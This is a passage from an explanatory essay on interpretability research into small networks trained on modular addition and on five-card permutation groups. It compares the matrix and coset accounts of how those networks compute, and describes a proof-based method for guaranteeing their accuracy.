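The rows are useful for different predictions, so we needn't choose one as the true one. McCracken and colleagues' description lets us predict how many circles a network will need for a larger modulus, but not what happens if we delete all the circles except one. In a Clock, the right answer's score should then be about the same for every pair of numbers, while in a Pizza it should fall towards zero for pairs that are nearly opposite. Someone who wants to know whether an edit tested on one network will work on another needs the finer description.

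This also affects weak universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks arrive at similar algorithms. The evidence from modular addition supports it for the second row of the table and contradicts it for the third.

### Matrices or cosets

A similar dispute arose over a harder task. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Researchers trained networks to predict that single rearrangement from the other two. Mathematicians call such a system a group and the combining operation its multiplication. Modular addition is a simpler example.

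In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two rearrangements. The circles are a special case, because a position on a circle corresponds to a rotation matrix. The three also found that networks used matrices from one family, but which ones a network learned varied from run to run.

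Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that respond to cosets, which are sets of rearrangements that share a certain property, such as the 24 of the 120 that move the first card to third place. A network can work out much of the answer by tracking such sets. If the first rearrangement moves a card from first place to third, and the second moves the card in third place to fifth, then together they move the card from first place to fifth. This reasoning doesn't seem to involve matrices.

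But it can be written as part of a matrix multiplication. Let B be a five-by-five table for the first rearrangement, with a 1 in row 3, column 1 if it moves a card from first place to third, and a 0 there otherwise. Fill in the other entries in the same way, and let A be the table for the second rearrangement. The rule for multiplying matrices gives the entry in row 5, column 1 of the product as

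A₅₁B₁₁ + A₅₂B₂₁ + A₅₃B₃₁ + A₅₄B₄₁ + A₅₅B₅₁.

In the example, the only nonzero term is A₅₃B₃₁, which equals 1. So belonging to one of these cosets is the same as having a 1 at a certain place in a matrix. A probe for matrix entries would succeed on a network that only tracked cosets, and a network that represents matrices might contain a neuron that responds to a coset. Evidence about which features are present can't show which of the two accounts is right here. The accounts differ over how the network combines the features and whether it has the rest of the matrix.

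In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to reconcile the two. They also set a more demanding test, turning their description of the networks into a proof that a given network gets at least a certain share of its answers right. If a description leaves out something that the network's accuracy depends on, the proof guarantees little. The earlier descriptions alone gave no useful guarantee. The new, more detailed description guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on the five-card task, but not for the rest. Verifying accuracy this way took about a third as long as checking every pair of rearrangements.
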